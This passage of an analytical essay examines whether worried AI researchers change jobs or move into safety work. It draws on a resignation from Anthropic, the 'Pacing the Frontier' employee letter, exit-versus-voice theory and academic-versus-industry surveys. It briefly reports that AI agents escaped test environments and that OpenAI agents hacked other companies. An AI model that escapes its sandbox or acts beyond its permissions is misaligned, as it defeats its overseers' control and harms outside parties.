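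It is less clear what he moved to. In October he told the New York City Council that the most advanced development might need some kind of slowdown, according to News.at's *KI-Experte erneuert Warnung vor "Auslöschung der Menschheit"* (2026). In November he spoke to protesters outside Anthropic's offices and told the news agency AFP that he planned to work for a nonprofit. According to the English version of AFP's report, he was considering safety research there, but according to the French version, Boursorama's *"Dingue" de voir l'IA aux mains de géants privés* (2026), he was considering research on forecasting the future. Both quote him as saying he would ideally like to do safety research but thinks there is not enough time, because the problem is now political.

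Coxon was interested in safety research but did not pursue it because he expected very dangerous systems by the end of 2027. Among Gates's interviewees, people who expected AGI sooner were somewhat more interested in alignment. That pattern may reverse among people who think only a year or two remains, since a three-year technical project would seem pointless to them and campaigning would seem urgent.

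Some of Coxon's colleagues shared his worries but stayed. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was right about the danger. Fortune (2026) reports that Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans within ten years above 10%, and said that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. Hubinger's job is to work on that problem, so he had an obvious reason to stay.

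Nicholas Joseph's case is harder to interpret. He led pretraining at Anthropic, the same kind of work Coxon gave up. In July 2026 he wrote that models were doing more of his team's work every month, and that a rapid acceleration "might be dangerous for society". He wanted the world to be able to slow down deliberately. He did not say the danger was a reason to stop doing pretraining, and he may well think it is more distant or less likely than Coxon does.

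In the thread translated in Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*, Coxon writes that many people at OpenAI have not deeply absorbed the risks, while people at Anthropic understand them well but expect nobody else to act responsibly, and conclude that they had better get there first. He thinks that conclusion requires extraordinary confidence that no better course exists. One reply is that a resignation slows nothing if rivals carry on, and Coxon accepts that his own would not slow the race by itself. Two people who agree on the size of the risk could still reasonably disagree about whether to leave, because they differ on how likely the companies are to coordinate. Coxon was fairly hopeful about coordination between American companies.

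### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

Joseph made his remarks in a comment on "Pacing the Frontier", a public statement by AI-company employees published on 28 July 2026. Coxon and Hubinger also signed it. A week earlier, OpenAI had revealed that its agents had escaped from a test environment and hacked at least two other companies, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

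The letter's signers warned that AI might soon automate AI research, and that systems could then improve faster than anyone could understand or control them. Each company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone. The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Most of the letter's text is in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

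The AI workers did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said they wanted the option of a pause rather than a pause itself (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

The letter had 1,134 signers at launch, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). A copy of the list saved that day, akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), shows 867 named and 267 anonymous signers. Of all the signers, 533 (47%) worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google, 62 at Meta and 18 elsewhere. Willison (2026) reported 1,324 signers a few days later.

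The 1,134 signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They also included recruiters, sales staff and a labour economist, so not all were researchers. Many of the researchers, such as Leike and Google's head of AI safety and alignment, Anca Dragan, already worked on safety, so they could not move into the field.

The comments differ widely. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not believe the current pace was dangerous yet, while his colleague Elizabeth Edwards-Appell called the industry's course "insane and suicidal". Danny Sawyer of Google thought an attempt at pacing could do more harm than good, but signed because a planned attempt would be better than a panicked one. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, valued the statement for making it widely known that coordination might be necessary. The Decoder's *Frontier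 AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* takes comments like these as evidence that signing did not mean agreement.

Some of the most worried signers worked on capabilities. David Clyde, on OpenAI's pretraining team, felt "quite afraid" of every path he could see without a negotiated slowdown in the near future. Swante Scholz of Google worried that his company was contributing to a race that made catastrophe more likely. Neither announced that he would leave. Most of the comments are about what governments and companies should do, so the letter is closer to the survey question about society's priorities than to Gates's question about a person's own research.

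Coxon resigned 42 days after the letter appeared. It is not known how many of the other signers have changed jobs since, or whether any moved into safety. Some must have moved for ordinary reasons. If people in these jobs leave at a rate of, say, 10% a year, about 13 of the 1,134 signers would have left in those six weeks even without the letter.

A follow-up study could start with the 867 public names, many of them listed with job titles. A researcher could sort these signers into safety, capabilities and other work as of July 2026, then check their public profiles after one and two years. The study would need a comparison group of colleagues in similar posts who did not sign, because otherwise a wave of moves into safety might only reflect where the companies were hiring. It would miss the 267 anonymous signers, who may include the people with the most reason to fear their employer's reaction.

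### Exit and voice

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman described two responses to an organisation that is getting worse, exit (leaving) and voice (staying and trying to change it by complaining, arguing or organising). Loyalty makes people more likely to try voice first. The possibility of exit can strengthen voice, because managers listen to people they might lose, but easy exit can also weaken it, because the people who care most may leave first.

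Leike raised objections and then left. Coxon signed the letter and left six weeks later, and Hinton left so that he could voice his concerns publicly. Hubinger stayed and said publicly that his employer had no plan.

Resigning is harder than signing a petition, so fewer people choose it. In Zhang's survey, more opponents of autonomous-weapons research said they would sign a petition against it than said they would resign or threaten to. The gap between signing and actually resigning is probably larger, because the survey grouped threats to resign with resignations.

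Signing "Pacing the Frontier" was also unusually comfortable, because the letter addressed the US government rather than the signers' employers, and Anthropic employees who signed were publicly agreeing with their chief executive. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* describes a letter in which nearly a thousand employees instead urged their own companies to resist military pressure for looser limits on the use of AI. That letter is closer to what Hirschman meant by voice, and is probably a better sign of what people will risk.

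Neither signature is a stated intention to change jobs. Signers of "Pacing the Frontier" asked a government to act and named no step of their own. People who speak up often do so because they want to stay. It would therefore be a mistake to count a capabilities researcher who signed in July and was still training models in November as an inclined abstainer, meaning someone who intends to act but doesn't.

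### When the employer decides

Employees can also change work because a manager tells them to. In 2026 Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, which is more people than MATS made offers to in its summer 2026 round. Any of these engineers may not have changed their minds about what to work on. Some may have wanted the move for years, while others may have disliked it and stayed for the salary or the shares.

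Most of this work also falls outside long-term safety, though security may be an exception where it stops a dangerous model from being stolen or escaping.

A study based on job titles would record such a reassignment as 150 people moving towards safety, and would record the opposite if the company moved them back to products the next year. OpenAI's decision to disband its Superalignment team did not mean that all the members had lost interest in alignment. To distinguish voluntary moves from assigned ones, a survey could ask whether people had requested the move, could have refused it, and would look for similar work elsewhere if the employer reversed it. Answers to the last question would be stated intentions, with the usual weaknesses, but would be more informative than the new job title.

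Reassigning researchers to safety work isn't evidence about why researchers choose safety careers, but it may still do a great deal for safety. An executive can redirect more skilled people in a month than a year of introductory calls can, and none of them has to find an opening or take a pay cut.

### Does a frontier company's safety team count?

Leike moved to a company that builds some of the world's most powerful models, where he does alignment research. MATS counts jobs at such companies among its alumni's successes, but some people who worry about AI think that working for them makes things worse. This disagreement affects how to interpret every placement figure in the field.

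One argument for joining an AI company is that a safety researcher there can study models before their release, with far more computing power than most universities have. She may find a problem in time to fix it, and her colleagues can use a new method in the next model without waiting for a paper. She can also argue against a release in the meetings where people decide on it. If the company is going to build the system anyway, it seems better that someone there understands how it could go wrong.

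Opponents reply that safety work helps the company to race. Leike and others developed a method of training AI systems on human judgements partly as alignment research, and companies then used it to turn raw language models into chatbots that people would pay for. A good safety team can also improve a company's reputation, which helps it recruit for capabilities work. Anthropic's reputation for safety helped it recruit Coxon, a pretraining specialist, who did capabilities work there for four months.

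Employees whose shares will be very valuable if the company succeeds also have an incentive to believe that its plan is sound. Coxon told Axios that he no longer had anything to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation", and that his colleagues' fear of OpenAI and of China was sometimes excessive and helped to justify pressing ahead. But someone who has just left may be biased towards thinking that leaving was right. Hubinger's reply is evidence against the strongest version of the worry about shares, because he said something very awkward for his employer while still working there. However, an alignment lead is a valuable employee, and a junior one might be less confident of avoiding consequences.

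Several signers of the letter who work on safety described the time pressure they face. Ethan Perez, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, wrote that safety teams have to "sprint" to prevent new risks every few months and will eventually need more time. His account can be used to argue for or against doing safety work at AI companies, since it shows that there is much to do there and that the companies set the pace.

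As with fellowship placements, a new recruit changes little if the company would otherwise have hired someone equally good. If she is better than the alternative, her effect depends on whether her work makes the next model safer by enough to outweigh making it arrive sooner, and on whether other companies would have built something as dangerous at about the same time. Nobody has measured either of these, and people who disagree about joining usually disagree about what other companies would have built.

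To count moves into safety research, it is enough to look at the work each person does. Someone who studies how to control systems more capable than today's does long-term safety research, whoever employs her. Whether her job makes the world safer overall is a separate question that also applies to a university laboratory that publishes methods any company can use. The employer's name alone does not show whether someone moved into safety research. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, joined Anthropic in May 2026. Fortune (2026) reports that he joined the pretraining team and said he was eager to get back to research. A tally of well-known people moving to a company with a reputation for safety would include him alongside Leike, though Karpathy took a capabilities job.

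### Why famous departures are a biased sample

Departures that make news, such as Hinton's and Coxon's, are not typical. Hinton was already famous when he left, but Coxon was not, and his post still had more than 115 million views. Gizmodo quotes him attributing its reach to "a question of timing", since it followed several incidents in which AI agents had escaped from their test environments. He acknowledged that he was revealing no secrets. Hubinger, who held much the same view of the risk but did not resign, got attention mainly by replying to Coxon's post.

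Press coverage also under-reports moves away from safety work. An engineer who leaves an alignment team for a better-paid capabilities job has no reason to announce that she has stopped worrying, and reporters would find little to write about if she did. The coverage misses people who quietly leave AI altogether and people who considered leaving but decided they could do more good by staying.

Some people can't speak freely. OpenAI used to ask departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise the company, or risk losing their vested shares. It dropped the requirement after journalists reported it in May 2024. Others would find it hard to leave at all. Leaving was easier for Hinton, who was at retirement age, and for Coxon, a young specialist with valuable shares in a previous employer, than it would be for an engineer with two children and a work visa. However frightened she was, she would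 be more likely to sign a letter anonymously than to resign in public.

Even a complete list of people who left over safety would not show how often worry leads to a move, because it would omit the people who had the same fears and stayed. Ten such resignations in a year would be 5% of 200 worried employees but 0.2% of 5,000. Estimating the rate would require asking all of a company's staff about their views in confidence and then tracking everyone, including those who leave without announcing it.

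## How academic and industry researchers differ

Surveys that compare academic and company researchers have mostly found small differences in their interest in safety work and concern about AI risk, and these could be due to chance. Most of the well-known resignations and open letters over AI risk have come from company staff, but this doesn't show that company researchers are more interested in safety work than academics. There is better evidence that the sectors differ in how freely people talk about extreme risks at work, and in what a researcher would have to do to start working on safety.

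### Interest and concern

The table shows the comparisons that have figures. "Industry" covers every kind of company, from start-ups to Google, and some people work in both sectors. The numbers after ± are standard errors.

| Source and question | Academia | Industry |
|---|---|---|
| Gates, 2022: interested in alignment work or already doing it | 13 of 40 (32%) | 3 of 11 (27%) |
| Gates, 2022: the same, without people already doing it | 10 of 37 (27%) | 3 of 11 (27%) |
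| Zhang and colleagues, 2019: familiarity with safety research, from 0 to 4 | 2.22 ± 0.07 (217 people) | 2.31 ± 0.11 (77 people) |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2019: priority for safety research, compared with people in neither sector (284 people in all) | −0.154 ± 0.165 | −0.162 ± 0.148 |
| Field, 2025: agreement that people overstate catastrophic risks, from 1 to 5 | 3.27 (about 55 people) | 3.57 (about 14 people) |
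| Field, 2025: agreement that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, from 1 to 5 | 3.95 (about 55 people) | 3.71 (about 14 people) |

Gates described academics as "a bit more interested" but gave no industry percentage in the written results. The 27% comes from subtraction. Of the 51 people who gave a clear answer, 16 were interested in alignment work or already did it. Thirteen of those 16 were among the 40 academics, which leaves three of the 11 people who worked only in companies or research institutes. All three interviewees who already did alignment research were academics, and without them the academic share is also 27%. With only 11 people in the industry group, the 95% interval for its share runs from 6% to 61%, so the interviews could not have detected even a fairly large difference.

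The two sectors also responded similarly to the risk arguments. Of the 68 academics who responded to both of Gates's arguments, 44% accepted both. The share in industry was slightly lower, but the error bars overlapped. People in industry tended to expect AGI sooner, though Gates considered this effect weak.

In the 2019 survey, academic and industry researchers differed in familiarity by 0.09 points, with a standard error of about 0.13, which is well within chance. For priority, Zhang and colleagues compared each sector with people who worked in neither, so the −0.162 for industry is relative to that group, not to academia. The difference between academia and industry is 0.008 points on a scale from −2 to 2, which is practically nothing.

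Academics were more likely to answer that survey. They made up 80% of respondents, compared with 68% of a sample of non-respondents. Zhang and colleagues also warn that a survey of conference authors may underrepresent industry researchers who focus on products and so publish less. The same applies to the Gates interviews and much of Field's sample. These studies would mostly miss engineers who improve search results and never submit a paper, and who may think differently about safety from colleagues who publish at NeurIPS.

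Academics surveyed in 2019 trusted OpenAI and DeepMind at least as much, on average, as industry researchers did. On a scale from 0 to 3, 92 academics rated their trust in OpenAI to develop advanced AI in the public interest at 1.55 on average, compared with 1.21 among 19 people in industry. For DeepMind, the averages were 1.41 and 1.39. The gap for OpenAI could be chance, and all these ratings predate ChatGPT. Still, the ratings are not evidence that academics stayed away from company safety teams because they distrusted these companies more than industry researchers did.

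Field gives averages by group but no standard errors or exact group sizes. Judging by the averages, about 55 respondents were academics and 14 worked in industry. Assuming that both groups varied as much as the whole sample, none of the nine differences between them is larger than about 1.3 standard errors, below the roughly two usually needed for statistical significance. The differences are also inconsistent. People in industry agreed more that others overstate catastrophic risks, but less that safety work often slows progress and wastes time (an average of 1.86, compared with 2.29 among academics).

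Academics in these samples are often PhD students, so a difference between sectors could be a difference between career stages. *Analysis of AI safety surveys for field building insights* reports that in the 2022 AI Impacts survey, researchers with up to five years' experience saw greater risks from advanced AI than their seniors did. Zhang's regression did not adjust for seniority. Separating the two effects would require comparing people of similar seniority, such as assistant professors and company scientists who finished their PhDs in the same year.

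### Two readings of the 2022 AI Impacts survey

Two people who have described how academic and industry researchers answered the 2022 AI Impacts survey disagree about which group was more concerned about existential risk. Ash Jafari reports in *Analysis of AI safety surveys for field building insights* that academics were "significantly more concerned" about existential risk, while industry researchers were significantly more concerned that humans would be unable to control AI. Gates, who had commented on Jafari's analysis and later used its charts, reports that industry researchers were more worried about both.

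Gates and Jafari agree on how academic and industry researchers compare in their views on loss of control. They disagree on how the two groups compare in their views on the chance of an "extremely bad" long-run outcome from high-level machine intelligence, which the survey defined as machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Neither gives percentages or the number of people in each sector alongside these statements, and Gates did not check Jafari's results. One of them may have misread a chart, or they may be describing different questions. The survey asked separately about AI causing human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, and "existential risk" describes that question at least as well.

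Jafari's version is possible because losing control of AI is only one way for things to go extremely badly. Academics could worry less about loss of control and still worry more overall, for example because they fear misuse. But chance could also produce this pattern, especially if different people answered the two questions.

The word "significantly" may also be too strong. The error bars in Jafari's charts show one standard error. If two such bars are equally long and only just fail to overlap, the p-value is about 0.16, well above the usual threshold of 0.05. Jafari says the analysis was not rigorous and was meant to give a general direction.

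At most, the 2022 survey suggests that industry researchers worried somewhat more about loss of control than academic researchers did. Showing whether either sector was more worried about AI overall would require recounting the answers, which is possible because AI Impacts made the data public.

### What people in each sector wanted

In early 2021, the organisation AI Safety Support surveyed people interested in AI safety. Jafari later compared the answers of academics with those of people who said they worked in industry. Eighty-nine people in industry and 31 academics answered a question about what would help them.

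Academics were much more likely to want reading lists, overviews of the field, and ideas for projects or problems. People in industry were much more likely to want jobs, internships and fellowships, or something that would help show employers they were suitable. They were also more concerned about funding, which surprised Jafari.

The result on funding has a fairly simple explanation. A PhD student or professor already has a stipend or salary and can often spend some of her time on a new topic. A software engineer who wants to try safety research may have to give up her salary first, so she needs funding from the start. Academics may still need grants to hire people or buy computing time, but they can start reading and try a small project without them.

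The survey is weak evidence about machine-learning researchers in general. All respondents already had some interest in safety, so the results can't show which sector was more interested. A former AI Safety Support staff member estimated that about half the respondents came from the audience of Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety. Many of the industry respondents may therefore have been programmers who had never done machine-learning research.

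The groups were also small, so if about half of the people in one sector want something, the share in the other has to differ by roughly 20 percentage points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. Jafari's summary doesn't include percentages, but the main pattern makes sense. It also resembles what Gates heard a year later from interviewees, most of them academics, who wanted a specific research question close to their current work.

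The former staff member recalled that somewhere between 20% and 70% of respondents wanted help that already existed but that they had not heard of. That range is too wide to be of much use, but even the lower end would mean that one respondent in five could have benefited from an up-to-date list. Several organisations have started new programmes since 2021, so the answers might be different now.

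### Talking about extreme risks at work

The clearest difference between the sectors comes from *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026), a study based on interviews with 25 researchers about the narrower subject of AI systems that could do AI research themselves. In an intelligence explosion, such systems would build better successors, which would build better ones in turn, until the process no longer required people.

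The interviews took place in August and September 2025 and lasted 40 to 60 minutes. Seven of the researchers worked at frontier companies, and four more used to. Field and colleagues defined frontier companies as xAI, Meta, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Nine researchers were academics, including five PhD students. Three worked at other companies and two at nonprofits.

All the participants from frontier companies said that they and their colleagues regularly discussed AI improving itself. One said that leaders brought up the worries on their own and encouraged staff to think about them. Another said that even colleagues who did not believe in AGI had these discussions at work.

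Academics described a more sceptical culture. A professor said that someone who doesn't criticise an idea can look as if they don't know enough, and a PhD student said that raising these scenarios in academia risks being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". A student who expects that reaction has reason to keep quiet about an interest in long-term safety, and may choose a less controversial thesis topic.

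Some of the evidence for this fear is weaker than the rest. The strongest claim, that academics can't talk about the subject because they might lose funding, came from a researcher at a frontier company, who may have been speaking from experience but was describing someone else's workplace. Another PhD student said only that most AI researchers don't think about the problem, which suggests inattention rather than fear.

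Greater openness also doesn't show that the companies have judged the risk correctly. Some participants thought company researchers were better informed because they had seen sceptical predictions repeatedly fail. Others pointed out that companies depend on investors and so have an incentive to exaggerate what their systems will do. Academics aren't neutral either, because they can remember, or have at least read about, decades of promises about AI that came to nothing.

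Researchers may also choose the sector that fits their existing views. Participants at frontier companies said that "deep believers" often leave academia for these companies. If people who expect rapid progress move to companies and people who doubt it stay in universities, the two cultures will diverge even if neither workplace changes anyone's mind.

The sample was small and not random. Field and colleagues invited 182 people and interviewed 25, ten of whom they found through personal and professional contacts. MATS funded the study. One person did the main coding of the interviews, and the language model Claude sorted participants into categories for the charts. The academics may also have been more interested in the subject than most, since the study recruited many participants because they had published papers or workshop papers on related topics. If so, the difference between frontier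 companies and ordinary university departments may be larger than it appeared in the interviews.

Academic and industry researchers differed less in concern about AI risk than in culture. Twenty of the 25 participants named automated AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Only 16 participants were non-academics, so at least four of the nine academics must have named it too.

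The finding applies to frontier companies, not to industry in general. A professor in China told Field and colleagues that Chinese AI companies focus on applications and making money, and don't think about AI taking over the world. An insurance company's machine-learning team may never discuss the subject either. The older surveys counted such people as industry alongside OpenAI staff, which could hide a difference between frontier companies and everyone else.

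The "Pacing the Frontier" letter, which concerned the same risk, is consistent with researchers discussing it openly. People who can discuss a risk with colleagues may find it easier to ask for a transfer to a safety team, but they don't necessarily want one.

### Freedom, pay and publications

Studies of how scientists choose employers help explain why researchers with similar interest in safety might make different career choices. For *Corporate Disruption in the Science of Machine Learning* (2016), Sam Work interviewed 12 machine-learning researchers in the United States, Canada and Britain about why they had chosen academia or industry. Work found them through one another's recommendations and did not ask about safety in particular. The interviews are also ten years old, so they are better evidence of the reasons researchers weigh than of how common each reason is today.

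Researchers in both sectors gave freedom as a main reason for their choice, but academics meant the freedom to choose their own topics, while people in industry meant freedom from having to raise money. One of Work's interviewees in industry felt less pressure from the company over the direction of their research than they had at a university, where they always had to produce the next paper. A professor with tenure and a flexible grant may be very free to take up alignment, but a junior colleague who needs more papers for promotion may have less freedom than an industry scientist with a patient manager.

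Some scientists will give up pay for scientific freedom. In *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004), the economist Scott Stern compared job offers made to the same biologists and found that firms that let scientists publish tended to offer lower wages. Comparing offers to the same person matters because the best scientists might get both higher pay and more freedom, which would hide the trade-off in a comparison between different people.

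People who prefer industry seem to have different priorities from the start. In *A Taste for Science?* (2010), Michael Roach and Henry Sauermann surveyed more than 400 science and engineering PhD students. Those who preferred industry cared less about independence and publishing, and more about salary and access to resources, than those who preferred academia. These are averages across many sciences, and the students were stating preferences, not choosing between real job offers.

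If machine-learning researchers are similar, a given safety job will attract people from one sector more than the other. A professor might turn down a highly paid job on a company's safety team because she couldn't choose her research problems or publish everything she found. A company engineer might turn down a university job in alignment because it would halve his income. Both might still be interested in safety.

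All of Work's interviewees in industry still cared about publishing. They understood that companies let researchers publish partly to attract other researchers. One company paid people extra for publishing, and a few interviewees said their employers could slow publication but did not prevent it. One interviewee at a start-up saw the chance to publish as the "prize" for the company's success. So academic and industry researchers differ in how much they can publish, but many in industry also want to.

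Ethical views can also affect where people work. In *Work*, researchers in both sectors said they disliked military funding, and one had left a nonprofit for a company partly for that reason. This is only one person, but the example shows that moving from a university or nonprofit to a company doesn't have to mean caring less about the consequences of one's research.

### Computing power, managers and movement between sectors

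In 2016, large datasets and computing facilities were already a reason to work in industry. One of Work's interviewees said that some machine-learning research could only be done in industry. Others thought this advantage mattered less, because researchers had to prove their results on public datasets.

A university group doing safety research can study small models, prove theorems about oversight, or look inside models that companies have released for download, but it can't easily test a company's most capable model before release or find out how a change in training affected that model's behaviour. An academic who wants to do that research has to join a company or a government institute, or persuade one to give her access.

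Company researchers depend more on managers' decisions than academics do. One of Work's interviewees was returning to a university because their employer had turned to outside clients and now wanted short-term results. Another had belonged to a group of well-known machine-learning researchers with a lot of independence, until the company laid off the whole group. As a professor, that person had far fewer resources but could decide how to use them. OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team in 2024, which shows that safety researchers face the same risk.

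Company managers can also make a move into safety work easier, as when Anthropic reassigned about 150 product engineers. A university president could hardly reassign professors to alignment research, and faculty would strongly resist an attempt.

None of Work's interviewees seemed to see any obstacle to moving between academia and industry. Two were on loan from universities to companies, and a few said that nearly everyone they had done their PhD with had gone into industry. Half mentioned that there were too few academic posts. Work cites an estimate from *Nature* that DeepMind had at least 144 researchers in 2016 and had hired 65% of them directly from academia.

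Most of the interviewees expected this to reverse when companies lost interest in machine learning, as they had with earlier kinds of AI, but ten years later companies are still interested. The 2016 figures don't show how many researchers leave universities today, but movement on a similar scale would affect every comparison between the sectors. For example, a PhD student surveyed as an academic may be at Google by the follow-up. If she then starts working on safety, the study has to record where she was both when she expressed interest and when she acted.

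New money may also change who enters a field. In a survey of about 700 neural-network researchers, published in 1990, those who had entered the field during a wave of excitement gave more weight to funding, financial rewards and recent successes, while those who had entered earlier were more likely to cite intellectual interest. Safety research has more money and prestige now than it did in 2022, so newcomers from both sectors may join for more practical reasons than the people Gates interviewed did, though that need not make their research worse.

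### Interest and opportunity

An academic who becomes interested in alignment can often add a project to her existing research. A company researcher paid to work on ad ranking usually can't spend a day a week studying deceptive language models. To do so, she would have to persuade her manager, transfer to another team or find a new employer.

There are exceptions on both sides. A PhD student may need his supervisor's permission, while a researcher at a frontier company may be able to join its safety team and keep her salary, shares and many of her colleagues. Her move could be easier than that of a professor who wants to change her whole group's direction. Separating companies with safety teams from those without would be useful, but the surveys in the table did not do this.

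These differences could make a follow-up study misleading. Suppose that 25 of 100 academics and 25 of 100 company researchers are interested in safety. Within a year, ten of the academics add a safety project and spend a fifth of their time on it, while two of the company researchers move to safety full time. Counting everyone who took some action would make academics look five times as likely to act, while counting only job changes would show two moves by company researchers and none by academics. Yet both groups would have contributed the same amount of research time, equivalent to two full-time researchers each.

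To avoid this, the study would also have to ask people whether they could start safety work in their current job and whose agreement they would need, and record how much of their time each step took. If interested company researchers acted less often only when they had no safety team to join, lack of opportunity would explain the difference. If they acted less often even when a team had openings and their managers would let them move, that would suggest they were less committed than interested academics or had more to lose.
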